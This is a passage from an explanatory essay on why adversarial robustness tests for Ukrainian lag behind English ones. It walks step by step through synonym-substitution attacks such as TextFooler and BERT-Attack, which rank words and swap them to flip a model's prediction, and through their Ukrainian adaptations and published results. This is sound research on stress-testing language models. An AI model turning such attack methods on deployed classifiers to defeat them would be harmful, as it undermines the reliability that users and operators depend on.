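# Why robustness tests for Ukrainian and similar languages lag behind those for English

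## How robustness tests work and what the English ones rely on

A robustness test checks whether a language model gives the same answer when the input changes in a way that should not matter. The tester takes a text that the model handles correctly, swaps a word for a synonym or adds a typo, and runs the model again. If the model classifies a film review as positive, for example, it should still do so when "flawless" replaces "perfect". Researchers have published ready-made tests for English since about 2018, and a software library released in 2020 bundled sixteen of them. Mudryi and Ignatenko wrote in *Precision vs. Perturbation* (July 2025) that "virtually no such diagnostics exist" for Ukrainian.

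The first systematic synonym test for Ukrainian adapts two English methods, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, and much of the work went into replacing components of those methods. The English methods require a source of synonyms, a part-of-speech tagger, a measure of sentence meaning and a stock of labelled texts, all of which English had by 2019.

### What accuracy on clean text hides

Researchers usually grade a language model by holding back part of a labelled collection during training and measuring the model's accuracy, which is the share of held-back texts it labels correctly. Accuracy can mislead because the held-back texts come from the same source as the training texts. Suppose the texts are film reviews, and "boring" appears almost only in the negative ones. A model can then learn to rely on that word instead of recognising the opinion. The held-back reviews contain the same pattern,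 so the model scores well on them, and the problem stays hidden until the model is given a negative review that uses a different word, such as "tedious".

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examined two English sentiment models, built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, that reached 92.7% and 94.8% accuracy on their standard test set. The researchers took tweets to airlines and replaced neutral words with other neutral words, such as "the" with "our". Each model changed its prediction in 10.2% of cases. Three commercial services, from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, failed the same test between 9.4% and 16.2% of the time. The two research models were trained on film reviews, which differ from tweets, and that may partly explain their failures. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answer for a tweet, because it only checks whether the prediction changes after a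 replacement that shouldn't affect it.

### Terms for words and for models

A lemma is the dictionary form of a word, as "go" is for "went". Inflection is a change in a word's form that marks case, number, gender, tense or person, as "faces" marks the plural of "face". Agreement is the rule that one word's form must match another's, as in "this book" but "these books". A morphologically rich language expresses much of its grammar through inflection, so one lemma has many forms. The Ukrainian noun книга ("book") has ten distinct forms across seven cases and two numbers, while English has only "book", "books" and a possessive. A low-resource language has little text, labelled data or software compared with English, and Mudryi and Ignatenko also count Ukrainian as low-resource.

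Most language models read text as subword tokens, which are pieces of words. A model might keep "cat" whole but split "motorcycling" into "motor", "cycl" and "ing". A masked language model learns to predict a hidden word from its context. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known example, and RoBERTa is a later relative. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, RoBERTa fills the gap in "I really ___ the flight" with "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" or "regret". "Regret" fits the grammar but reverses the meaning. A sentence encoder turns a whole sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. "How can I become more vocal?" and "How can I become more outspoken?" should get nearly identical vectors. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they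 are at right angles.

### The formal definition and the measures

Mudryi and Ignatenko write the original text as a list of words, $x_{orig} = [w_1, \dots, w_n]$. An altered text $x_{adv}$ is an adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

$$f_{human}(x_{adv}) \approx f_{human}(x_{orig})$$

$$f_{model}(x_{adv}) \neq f_{model}(x_{orig})$$

$$\lVert x_{adv} - x_{orig} \rVert_0 \leq k$$

The two texts differ in at most $k$ words and mean the same to a human reader, but the model gives them different answers. The double bars with the small zero count substitutions. A synonym-substitution attack searches for such a text by replacing words with synonyms until the answer changes or the search reaches a limit. "Attack" is the usual term even when nobody intends harm.

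The first line is the difficult one to test, because a program can run the model and count words but cannot compute what a human reader understands. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019), the paper that introduced TextFooler, therefore uses an automatic score instead of a reader's judgment: the altered text must satisfy $Sim(X_{adv}, X) \geq \epsilon$, where $Sim$ is a similarity function and $\epsilon$ a threshold. Most of the English resources discussed below replace part of that human judgment.

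Four figures describe the outcome of an attack. The accuracy drop is the accuracy on the original texts minus the accuracy on the altered ones, in percentage points. The attack success rate relates that drop to where the model began:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{A_{orig} - A_{adv}}{A_{orig}}$$

Attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns wrong. The share of words changed shows how much of the text the attack had to rewrite. Queries per text is the number of times the attack ran the model on each text, a rough measure of the work required.

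When TextFooler attacked BERT on short film reviews, accuracy fell 74.5 points, from 86.0% to 11.5%. The attack therefore succeeded on about 87% of the reviews BERT had originally classified correctly. It changed 16.7% of the words and needed 166 queries per review, with reviews averaging 20 words. The drop in points is a poor way to compare the fragility of models that start with different accuracy, because a model that starts at 50% cannot lose more than 50 points.

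### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler treats the model as a "black box". It can use the model's answers and confidence scores, but not its internals. It processes each text as follows.

1. It ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls, $I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$, where $F_Y$ is the confidence in label $Y$ and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ the text without the word. If the deletion alone flips the label, the score also includes the rise in confidence for the new label. Function words such as "the" and "when" then drop out, by way of stop-word lists from the NLTK and spaCy toolkits.
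2. For the most important word, it fetches up to 50 nearest neighbours from a special set of word vectors, and keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
3. It discards every candidate whose part of speech differs from the original's, as judged by spaCy's tagger.
4. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and discards those that shift the sentence too far, as judged by the Universal Sentence Encoder, an English sentence encoder from Google.
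5. It runs the model on what is left. If one or more candidates flip the label, it picks the one that stays closest to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that hurts the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

Mudryi and Ignatenko describe the first step as masking each word, as BERT-Attack does, but the original TextFooler deletes the word instead. In the fourth step, the published pseudocode compares each new candidate with the text as changed by earlier replacements, while Jin and colleagues describe comparing it with the original text in the accompanying prose. Under the pseudocode version, small shifts in meaning could add up over several replacements without any single one crossing the threshold.

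Jin and colleagues also tested the attack with individual steps removed. When they chose words at random instead of by ranking, BERT's accuracy on film reviews was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. On news topics it was 80.8%, compared with 12.5%. Removing the sentence-similarity check made the attack somewhat stronger but the text worse. In one review, "melrose place" became "melrose mise", where the full method had produced "melrose spot".

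I take this to matter a good deal for other languages.

The ranking accounts for most of the attack's effect. It needs only a stop-word list and access to the model, so it should run on Ukrainian as easily as on English. The steps that keep the altered text readable rely on the other language-specific resources.

### Where the synonyms come from

The word vectors in the second step are designed to separate synonyms from opposites, which ordinary word vectors often place close together. Software usually learns a word's vector from the words that appear around it in large collections of text, and opposites appear in similar contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) shows that in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the three nearest neighbours of "east" are "west", "north" and "south", and the neighbours of "expensive" include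 "cheaper" and "inexpensive". A synonym test that used such vectors could turn a bad review into a good one and then count the model's correct change of answer as an error.

Counter-fitting is their repair. It starts from finished vectors $V$, a list $A$ of antonym pairs and a list $S$ of synonym pairs, and looks for new vectors $V'$ that minimise the sum of three costs, all weighted equally:

$$\text{total cost} = AR + SA + VSP$$

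$$AR(V') = \sum_{(u,w)\in A} \max\big(0,\ \delta - d(\mathbf{v}'_u,\mathbf{v}'_w)\big)$$

$$SA(V') = \sum_{(u,w)\in S} \max\big(0,\ d(\mathbf{v}'_u,\mathbf{v}'_w) - \gamma\big)$$

Here $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity. The antonym term $AR$ pushes opposites apart until their distance reaches $\delta$, which Mrkšić and colleagues set to 1, the distance between vectors at right angles. The synonym term $SA$ pulls synonyms together, with $\gamma = 0$. The last term, $VSP$, penalises any increase in distance between former neighbours, which preserves the other information in the vectors. If "expensive" and "inexpensive" began with a cosine of 0.8, their distance would be 0.2 and the antonym penalty 0.8. At a cosine of 0 the penalty is zero, and the pair is far below TextFooler's cut-off of 0.7.

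The computation takes less than two minutes on a laptop. What it consumes took much longer to make: 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. They come from PPDB, a large database of English paraphrases, and from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English in which people recorded the relations between word senses. To check the result, Mrkšić and colleagues used yet another English resource, SimLex-999, a list of word pairs that human raters had ranked by similarity. Agreement with the raters rose from 0.41 to 0.58 for the GloVe vectors, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for a stronger set called Paragram. WordNet's antonyms alone produced the whole gain for Paragram and most of it for GloVe, so the valuable ingredient seems to be a good handmade list of opposites. (Mudryi and Ignatenko call TextFooler's vectors counter-fitted fastText vectors; Mrkšić and colleagues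 worked from GloVe and Paragram.)

Even after counter-fitting, a word's neighbours can't all be used as substitutes. The neighbours of "east" include "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly", and those of "expensive" include the verb "afford". The part-of-speech filter is needed to remove candidates like these.

### One sentence through the machine

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a short example of an attack on a BERT sentiment model. The model rates "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, and "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100%. The paper gives only these two sentences, so the steps between them below are reconstructed from the algorithm, using a plausible list of candidate replacements.

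TextFooler first deletes each word of "Perfect performance by the actor" in turn. Deleting "perfect" leaves no praise, so it presumably lowers the model's confidence in the positive label the most, and "perfect" ranks first. TextFooler drops "by" and "the" from the ranking because they are stop words. It then looks up the neighbours of "perfect" and might find "flawless", "spotless", "ideal", "perfection" and "perfectly". The tagger rules out the noun "perfection" and the adverb "perfectly", and the sentence encoder rules out any candidate that makes the sentence too different from the original. TextFooler tries the remaining candidates on the model. If "flawless" and "ideal" leave the label positive and "spotless" turns it negative, TextFooler chooses "spotless" and stops, having changed one word in five. This takes one query for the original sentence, five for the deletions and one for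 each remaining candidate.

The method inserted "spotless" in exactly the form the vectors supplied. This works because an English adjective has the same form beside any noun. None of the five steps could have adjusted an ending. Where English does inflect, errors get through. In an example from Jin and colleagues, "their computer animated faces are very expressive" becomes "their computer animated face are very affective". In another, a man who "is biking" becomes a man who "is motorcycle". The filter apparently allows "face" to replace "faces" because both are nouns. In a language where nearly every noun, adjective and verb carries an ending, such errors would probably occur at most swaps.

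### BERT-Attack

In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) replaced the fixed list of neighbours with a masked language model. They objected that synonym lists ignore the sentence around the word. BERT takes that context into account, so they used one copy of BERT to find the words that would cause errors in another.

BERT-Attack ranks words much as TextFooler does, but masks each word instead of deleting it. It then keeps only a set percentage of the most important words as candidates for replacement. To find replacements, it gives BERT the unmasked sentence. If BERT were given only "I like the ___", "dog" would fit as well as "cat", and the replacement would have nothing to do with the original. With "cat" left in place, the model's most probable words for that position tend to stay near the original meaning. One pass through BERT yields the top $K$ proposals for every position, which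 is the main reason the method is fast. On long film reviews it took 16 seconds per text, compared with 42 for TextFooler.

When BERT splits a word into $t$ tokens and proposes $K$ replacements for each, there are $K^t$ combinations. The program joins them back into words, has BERT score how natural each one is, and keeps the best. How the program handles split words matters only moderately in English, because most common words are single tokens. When Li and colleagues skipped split words, accuracy on Yelp reviews after the attack was 7.1%, compared with 5.1% for the full method.

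The method still relies on English word lists. It uses NLTK to drop stop words. For sentiment tasks, it also removes antonyms using a dictionary that Li and colleagues credit to the counter-fitting paper, because BERT alone does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms. Like TextFooler, it sets a threshold on the Universal Sentence Encoder's score.

### What the two attacks did to BERT

The figures below come from Li and colleagues, who ran both attacks on BERT models with 1,000 test texts per task. Accuracies are in percent, and TextFooler's figure comes first in the last two columns.

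| Task | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack | Words changed (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG's News) | 94.2 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 22.0 / 15.4 | 357 / 213 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.9 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 6.1 / 4.4 | 1,134 / 454 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 95.6 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 12.8 / 4.1 | 743 / 273 |
| Fake news detection | 97.8 | 19.3 | 15.5 | 11.7 / 1.1 | 4,403 / 1,558 |
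| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI, second sentence altered) | 89.4 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 18.5 / 12.4 | 60 / 16 |

The Yelp figures vary a little between publications, and even within one. Jin and colleagues give 97.0% before the attack in their results table but 95.6% in their text. The difference does not matter here.

These results are dated. They come from a version of BERT with 110 million parameters, with a separate copy trained for each task. They also describe the worst case that a search could find, which is far from what happens when an ordinary writer picks a different word. An example that fools one model may not fool another. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT the film reviews that had fooled an older type of network, BERT still classified 87.9% of them correctly. Altered texts made for one model can therefore make another look more robust than it is, so a fair comparison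 requires running the attack separately on each. There is also a serious dispute about whether the altered texts kept their meaning.

### The English resources behind each step

| Step | English resource | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Choose texts with known answers | Labelled datasets such as Yelp (560,000 training texts), SNLI (570,000 sentence pairs) and AG's News (120,000) | A target model to train, and correct answers to test it on |
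| Leave function words alone | Stop-word lists in NLTK and spaCy | Protection against broken grammar |
| Propose replacements (TextFooler) | Counter-fitted vectors, made with PPDB and WordNet | Synonyms without the antonyms |
| Propose replacements (BERT-Attack) | English BERT, plus an antonym dictionary for sentiment tasks | Words that fit the sentence |
| Keep the grammar | spaCy's part-of-speech tagger (TextFooler) | A noun for a noun, a verb for a verb |
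| Keep the meaning | Universal Sentence Encoder | A score in place of a human reader |
| Run the attack and compare models | The TextAttack library | Ready-made attacks, models and datasets |

TextAttack, the library in the last row, did a lot to make such tests routine. Morris and colleagues noticed that the published attacks mostly recombined the same parts, and split each attack into four: a goal (flip the label, for instance), a set of constraints, a way to generate changes and a search method. TextAttack offers sixteen attacks in this form, each run with a single command, and came with 82 trained models to try them on.

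Because the attacks share parts, many also depend on the same linguistic resources. According to the library's catalogue, six of the sixteen attacks take their replacements from counter-fitted vectors, and four check meaning with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Another takes synonyms directly from WordNet. A language without counter-fitted vectors therefore lacks what six of the English attacks need, and building the vectors would make all six usable. Only a few attacks, mainly those that scramble letters or delete words, need almost no linguistic resources.

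### From attacks to fixed test sets

Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList method borrows from software testing. The tester lists abilities a model should have, such as handling negation or names, and checks each with simple cases, with input changes that should not affect the answer, and with input changes that should shift it in a known direction. The tool produces cases in bulk by combining sentence templates with suggestions from RoBERTa and synonyms from WordNet.

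*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a fixed test set made by applying 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English tasks. The set includes only examples that fooled several models and that human annotators still gave the original label, a filter that removed about 90% of the automatic output. ELECTRA-large, a strong model at the time, averaged 41.69 on the 4,978 examples in the final set, compared with 93.16 on the ordinary versions.

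*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) altered the instructions given to models instead of the text. It produced 4,788 altered instructions for 8 tasks and 13 datasets, using seven methods that included TextFooler and BERT-Attack. In its results table, TextFooler cut performance by 31% on average and BERT-Attack by 33%, both less than the 39% given for word-level attacks in the introduction. The average drop by model ranged from 8% for GPT-4 to 69% for Vicuna, a small open model.

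### English testing in 2026

By 2026, researchers were testing general-purpose chat models and also using a chat model to write the replacements. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 19 February 2026) altered three English test sets, MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA, and ran 23 models on the original and altered versions. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. In SQuAD, the model must copy the answer out of a Wikipedia passage. AMEGA consists of open questions about clinical cases, and another model marks the answers out of 50 points against medical guidelines.

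The researchers made two altered versions of each. For the lexical version, they instructed Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to rewrite every item with synonyms while keeping the meaning and the technical terms. For the syntactic version, spaCy's English parser identified the subject, object and clauses of each sentence, a set of rules selected a permissible change, such as active to passive, and Llama made the change. Llama supplies the synonyms in place of counter-fitted vectors or WordNet, so at least the lexical part of the method no longer depends on an English word list.

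Replacing words with synonyms lowered scores more than changing sentence structure did. On MMLU, accuracy fell by an average of 7.72 points with synonyms and 1.64 with changed syntax. On SQuAD, F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell by 3.38 and 2.72 points, and on AMEGA scores fell by 1.25 and 0.54 points out of 50. These drops are not comparable with the 80 points that BERT lost, because TextFooler searches for the worst swap for one particular model, while Kostić and colleagues rewrote each item once, without reference to any model's weaknesses.

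The study's summary goes slightly beyond its table in two places. It reports significant losses from synonyms across nearly all models and tasks, which holds for MMLU (22 of 23 models) but not for AMEGA, where only 9 of the 23 individual drops are significant. It also reports that larger models lose more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and drop. But the smallest models had very little accuracy to lose. One with 270 million parameters started at 13.3%, and one with a billion started at 25.7%, about what guessing among four options would give. As a share of starting accuracy, the loss is roughly 10% to 15% for every model that began above 55%, from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B, so by this measure size makes little difference. Some of the loss may also come from the rewriting itself, since the study's own sample question changes Maslow's "Hierarchy of needs" to a "Ladder of necessities".

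The models' ranking hardly changed on MMLU, where the rank correlation between the original and the lexical version was 0.98 (1 means an identical order). The correlation was lower on SQuAD (0.93) and AMEGA (0.89). On SQuAD, for example, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th place. *Brittlebench*, a wider collection of prompt changes from March 2026, suggests somewhat larger changes in ranking.

Across six multiple-choice test sets, *Brittlebench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.87 after lexical paraphrase when the models see no worked examples, and 0.93 when they see a few. It includes Claude Opus 4.5, which held up better on most of the test sets when it reasoned step by step before answering. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (August 2026) applies word-level changes to four English reasoning tests and runs them on GPT-5.4, once with reasoning switched off and once with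 it set to high.

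## Finding Ukrainian synonyms without the English resources

In English, TextFooler takes its synonyms from counter-fitted vectors. Mudryi and Ignatenko report that no such vectors exist for Ukrainian, so they first tried ordinary ones. They used a published set made with fastText, a program that learns word vectors from large amounts of text. The 15 nearest neighbours of хороший ("good") included нехороший ("not good") and поганий ("bad"). Searches for other words often returned more forms of the same word. Mudryi and Ignatenko judged the vectors unreliable for finding synonyms and turned to a dictionary.

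The opposites appear because, as in English, "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts. fastText also builds a word's vector partly from the letter sequences inside the word, so words that share most of their letters tend to end up close together. Нехороший contains the whole of хороший, and the adjective's other forms, such as хорошого and хорошому, share nearly all of it. Хороший has fourteen distinct forms, so the other thirteen could take up most of a list of 15 neighbours, leaving little room for synonyms.

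Mudryi and Ignatenko write that counter-fitting the Ukrainian vectors would take significant resources, and they leave it out. But the method needs little computation, and they already had online dictionaries of synonyms and antonyms, so it might be worth trying for Ukrainian. The dictionaries mostly list lemmas, however, while fastText has a separate vector for every form. Counter-fitting with the pair хороший and поганий would push apart only those two forms, and someone would have to extend the pair to all the others. False synonym pairs would also damage the vectors, because counter-fitting pulls all listed synonyms together.

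### Ukrainian WordNets

A WordNet groups words into synonym sets, or synsets, each with one meaning. Mudryi and Laba (2025), in *From Benchmark to Better Embeddings*, rejected the Ukrainian WordNet released in 2024 because each synset holds only one lemma, so it can't supply synonyms. Its developers mapped the synsets to Wikipedia articles, which have one title each, and this is probably the cause. Romanyshyn and Chaplynskyi, in *hypernymy pairs*, a dataset of related Ukrainian terms, note that every term is an unprocessed Wikipedia title, sometimes with an explanation still in brackets. Such titles are nearly all nouns, but a test on reviews depends heavily on adjectives and verbs.

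A separate project, Ukrajinet, is much larger, with 153,683 words and phrases in 124,214 synsets (Vakulenko, 2025, *Lexicographic Post-processing and Refinement Issues in Wordnets*). It began with two physics dictionaries and later added a Ukrainian translation of the Open English Wordnet. The English original has more than 120,000 synsets (Bond, 2026, *Open Multilingual Wordnet*), so the translation probably makes up nearly all of Ukrajinet. Ukrajinet has only about 1.24 entries per synset, so many synsets may hold a single word, although the average membership is probably somewhat higher because one word can belong to several synsets.

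Translated synsets are risky for a synonym test. Vakulenko's example is an English synset for "put", in the sense of causing something to be in a certain state, which corresponds to three Ukrainian verbs: викликати (to put someone in a mood), оформляти (to put something in proper form) and упорядковувати (to put something in order). A program that found all three in one synset would swap verbs that can't replace each other. Vakulenko writes that machine translation of individual words into Ukrainian is often wrong and that people still have to correct it by hand. He also argues for a stricter rule, under which two words share a synset only if they can replace each other in every context. A synonym-substitution attack needs that property, though perhaps few pairs would qualify. Neither of the two Ukrainian robustness papers uses Ukrajinet.

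Polish is better placed because lexicographers in Wrocław have been building its WordNet, plWordNet, since the mid-2000s, working from Polish material instead of translating the English synsets. A robustness test for Polish can therefore start from synonym sets that describe Polish usage. Slovak has a smaller WordNet, still in development, with 25,000 synsets mapped to English ones, according to the project's page, *slovak wordnet*.

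### The dictionary that took their place

Both Ukrainian papers use synonimy.info, an online synonym dictionary. Mudryi and Ignatenko say it has 15,000 entries, while Mudryi and Laba say it has 9,200 synonym groups. Neither paper explains the difference, but one figure may count headwords and the other sets of synonyms. In the version that Mudryi and Ignatenko used, the median word has 16 synonyms and the mean is 29, because a few words have very long lists. They capped these lists at 200 synonyms.

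Unlike word vectors, dictionary lists have no similarity scores, so a tester can't raise the cut-off when the candidates look poor, and an obsolete synonym counts as much as an exact one. The dictionary also contains pairs that few readers today would accept as synonyms, such as пес ("dog") and посіпака ("henchman"), presumably because пес can also be an insult for someone's lackey. Mudryi and Ignatenko cleaned the lists as follows.

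1. They discarded duplicates and badly formatted entries.
2. They removed words that differed from the original only in grammatical form.
3. They removed antonyms by checking the lists against a second online dictionary, antonimy.info.
4. They added some synonyms by hand from an established Ukrainian synonym dictionary of 1999, to improve coverage of the words that most affected the models' answers.
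5. They read through part of the result to confirm that the replacements kept the grammar and the meaning. They do not say how large a part.

During the attack, a separate program puts each chosen lemma into the form the sentence requires.

The cleaning removed formal faults but left some pairs that were only loosely synonymous. Mudryi and Ignatenko list the ten replacements that most often changed a model's answer. Зручно ("comfortably") became вигідно ("profitably"), and рекомендувати ("to recommend") became відрекомендовувати, which usually means to introduce a person. Товар ("goods") became крам, an old-fashioned word for wares. Хороший ("good") became непоганий ("not bad"), a reasonable synonym but a less enthusiastic one, which alone might justify a lower score in reviews rated from 1 to 5.

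### One list for several meanings

A worse problem is that the dictionary does not help the program choose among a word's meanings. Команда can mean a team or an order, and повеління is a synonym only in the sense of an order. One news headline in the test contained the words Команди Формули-1 показали нові машини ("Formula 1 teams showed new cars"). TextFooler replaced Команди with Повеління, which turned the teams into "commands", and also swapped the verb. The model then classified the headline as technology instead of sport.

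Inflection adds to these errors, because forms of unrelated words can coincide. A Telegram post in the test reported that an army had struck a district twice від ранку ("since morning"). The attack changed this to від вавку, from вавка, a child's word for a sore. Ранку is a form of both ранок ("morning") and ранка ("small wound"), and the software probably picked the wrong lemma. Mudryi and Ignatenko used pymorphy2 for this step. *Tools*, a catalogue of software for Ukrainian, describes it as an analyser "without disambiguation".

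Mudryi and Ignatenko say they deliberately kept the method naive to match the English attacks and allow a direct comparison. The English version of TextFooler has no sense check either. They recommend adding one in future tests and name three possible sources: the Ukrainian Sense Dictionary, texts in which people have marked the sense of each word, and a disambiguation model for Ukrainian that Laba and colleagues published in 2023. An attack with such a check would first identify which meaning of команда the headline uses and then offer only synonyms of that meaning. It would need both a program that identifies the right sense and a dictionary that groups synonyms by sense.

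*Watset* (2017) suggests a way to produce the sorted dictionary from a plain one. It treats a synonym dictionary as a network in which each line joins two synonyms, and automatically divides the network into synsets. Among the synonyms of команда, words for groups of people would mostly connect to each other, as would words for orders, with few lines between the two clusters. The method doesn't need an existing WordNet. For Russian, the researchers built a network of 83,092 words from Wiktionary and two other dictionaries.

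*An Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation System for Under-Resourced Languages* (2018) then chooses among the synsets that contain the word $w$. It takes the one closest to the sentence:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s \ni w} \cos(\mathbf{v}_{sentence}, \mathbf{v}_s)$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_{sentence}$ is the sentence's vector. In one version of the system, $\mathbf{v}_s$ is the average of the synset's word vectors. With "Formula 1" and "cars" in the headline, the system should choose the cluster of words for groups. Ordinary fastText vectors might work fairly well here, because the choice depends on topic, which they capture more easily than the difference between synonyms and opposites. Neither Ukrainian robustness paper tested this approach.

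Some evidence suggests that current models struggle to separate the senses of Ukrainian words. The *Ukrainian Visual Word Sense Disambiguation Benchmark* (2026) gives a model an ambiguous word with very little context and ten pictures, and the model must pick the picture that fits. Mudryi and Laba tested six multilingual models that match text with images, and the best chose correctly 43.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A text-based sense check could probably do better, because a full sentence provides more context than this benchmark does.

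### Proposals from a masked language model

BERT-Attack gets its replacements from a masked language model, which uses the whole sentence as context and so might be expected to preserve the meaning. Mudryi and Ignatenko used XLM-RoBERTa-large, trained on about 100 languages, and took its 128 most probable words at each position. They kept a word only if its probability exceeded 0.04, it contained no non-Ukrainian characters and its lemma differed from the original word's. The probabilities at one position add up to at most 1, so no more than 24 words can exceed 0.04, and the limit of 128 has no effect.

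Mudryi and Ignatenko also required a cosine similarity above 0.33 between the fastText vectors of the old word and the new one. This check is weak because fastText also gives high scores to opposites and to words that merely share a topic. In a review that praised some biscuits, the attack changed печиво ("biscuits") to молоко ("milk"), which fits the sentence but describes a different product. One of its ten most frequent successful swaps changed млрд ("billion") to млн ("million"). The English BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms in sentiment tasks. Mudryi and Ignatenko describe no such step for their version, although they had used antonimy.info to clean the synonym lists.

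### The similarity filter

In English, TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to reject candidates that change the meaning, but this encoder is not available for Ukrainian. Mudryi and Ignatenko replaced it with a multilingual encoder, paraphrase-xlm-r-multilingual-v1, and accepted a change when the cosine similarity between the original and the altered text was at least 0.7. The examples with the "commands of Formula 1" and the child's sore must both have passed this check.

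A cosine similarity of 0.7 can mean different things in different encoders. Two unrelated sentences might typically score 0.1 in one encoder and 0.5 in another, depending on how each learned to arrange its vectors. The same threshold would then be strict in the first and lenient in the second. A threshold may not carry over between languages within one encoder either. If the encoder was trained on much less Ukrainian than English, its scores for Ukrainian may fall too little when the meaning changes, or too much when a word is replaced with a harmless but rare synonym.

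The length of the text also matters. As a rough model, suppose that an encoder simply averages the vectors of the words, that all these vectors have length 1 and that they stand at right angles to each other. If an attack replaces $m$ of the $n$ words with unrelated ones, the similarity is

$$\cos = \frac{n-m}{n}$$

The average headline in the Ukrainian news data has about 11 words, and the average Telegram post about 83. Under this model, a headline with three unrelated words would pass a threshold of 0.7, and so would a post with 24. Real encoders do more than take an average, and they give some words more weight than others. But a single wrong word in a long post will usually change the score very little, however much it changes the meaning.

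A tester could set the threshold properly by asking Ukrainian readers to judge a few hundred altered texts, then choosing the value that best separates the acceptable texts from the rest. Mudryi and Ignatenko describe no such calibration. Encoders are available. *Tools* lists LaBSE, which covers 109 languages, and a paraphrase encoder fine-tuned for Ukrainian, but each would need its own threshold.

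The choice of encoder could also affect the comparison between models. The filter's encoder belongs to the XLM-RoBERTa family, as do two of the three target models, XLM-RoBERTa itself and a multilingual sentence encoder that Mudryi and Ignatenko call SBERT. If the filter and one of these targets misinterpret the same Ukrainian word, the filter may reject a replacement that would have caused the target to make an error. Both targets would then look more robust than they are compared with the third, the Ukrainian model Ukr-RoBERTa. The published results don't show whether this happened.

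### Letting GPT-4o choose the words

Mudryi and Laba gave most of this work to GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI. They wanted to know how well a model finds the picture for a Ukrainian caption when one noun in it changes. Their prompt sets out the following procedure.

1. GPT-4o reads the whole caption and finds all its nouns.
2. It proposes up to five synonyms for each noun, if that many exist.
3. For each synonym, it rewrites the caption with that noun replaced wherever it occurs, keeps the meaning and adjusts the grammatical case if necessary.
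4. It returns the noun, the synonym and the new caption in a fixed format that a program can read.

This replaces the vectors, the dictionary, the sense check and the inflection program with a single prompt. Because the prompt includes the sentence, the model should rarely confuse a team with an order. But nothing outside the model limits what counts as a synonym, and the prompt's example is loose. In "The student was browsing a textbook in the library", it replaces "library" with "reading room", which is only part of a library.

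The hybrid method adds the dictionary back. For each noun, a program looks up candidates in synonimy.info and inserts them into the same prompt. GPT-4o selects at most ten that suit the caption and inflects them. The dictionary supplies words that the model would not have produced, and the model discards those that belong to another sense of the noun. When Mudryi and Laba reviewed the results by hand, the hybrid method performed best and the dictionary alone did far worse. They published some of the replacements from that review, with the number of times each occurred.

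| Original noun | GPT-4o alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| капелюх ("hat") | шапка ("cap"), 18; панама ("panama hat"), 4 | капелюшок ("little hat"), 18; бриль ("straw hat"), 12 |
| собака ("dog") | друг ("friend"), 1 | пес ("male dog"), 7; псиний ("doggish"), 6; цуцик ("puppy"), 6; шавка ("cur"), 4; the dog names Бровко and Барбос, 3 each |

Mudryi and Laba conclude that GPT-4o tends to drift towards hypernyms (broader terms, such as "animal" for "dog"), while the hybrid consistently keeps the sense. These examples support only part of that. "Cap" is not a broader term for "hat", nor is "friend" for "dog". The hybrid's replacements have faults too, since "straw hat" and "puppy" are narrower than the originals and псиний is an adjective. In a picture search, a caption about a straw hat may no longer describe the picture. The hybrid does seem to remove the worst dictionary entries. The plain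 dictionary method replaced "dog" with свинюка ("swine") seven times, and that word is absent from the hybrid's list.

GPT-4o on its own also struggles to produce rare and regional words, such as хата ("cottage"). A robustness test needs some of these because ordinary Ukrainian writers use them. Mudryi and Laba tested an image model that found the bicycle in a picture when the caption used велосипед ("bicycle") but matched it less well when the caption used ровер, a less common synonym. A test containing only the words GPT-4o readily offers could miss such failures.

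Both newer methods depend on GPT-4o's command of Ukrainian, which Mudryi and Laba did not test separately. They chose the model because their university had credits for it and, as a safeguard, reviewed 500 replacements per method. Results in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) give some reason for caution. Galeshchuk and colleagues worked with professional linguists and Ukraine's state language commission to prepare 347 multiple-choice questions on grammar, word choice and spelling. The strongest large model answered 59.6% correctly, compared with about 22% for guessing. Each question can require up to a dozen separate judgements, so the score doesn't mean that the model gets four forms in ten wrong. A model that made each judgement correctly 96% of the time would answer a twelve-judgement question correctly only about 61% of the time.

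A test written by GPT-4o would also be a doubtful test of GPT-4o. It would contain mostly words that the model had proposed or had recognised as synonyms in a list, and the model would probably handle these better than words a writer had chosen. The hybrid method reduces this problem because its candidates come from a dictionary, but GPT-4o still selects which to keep.

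## Fitting a replacement into an inflected sentence

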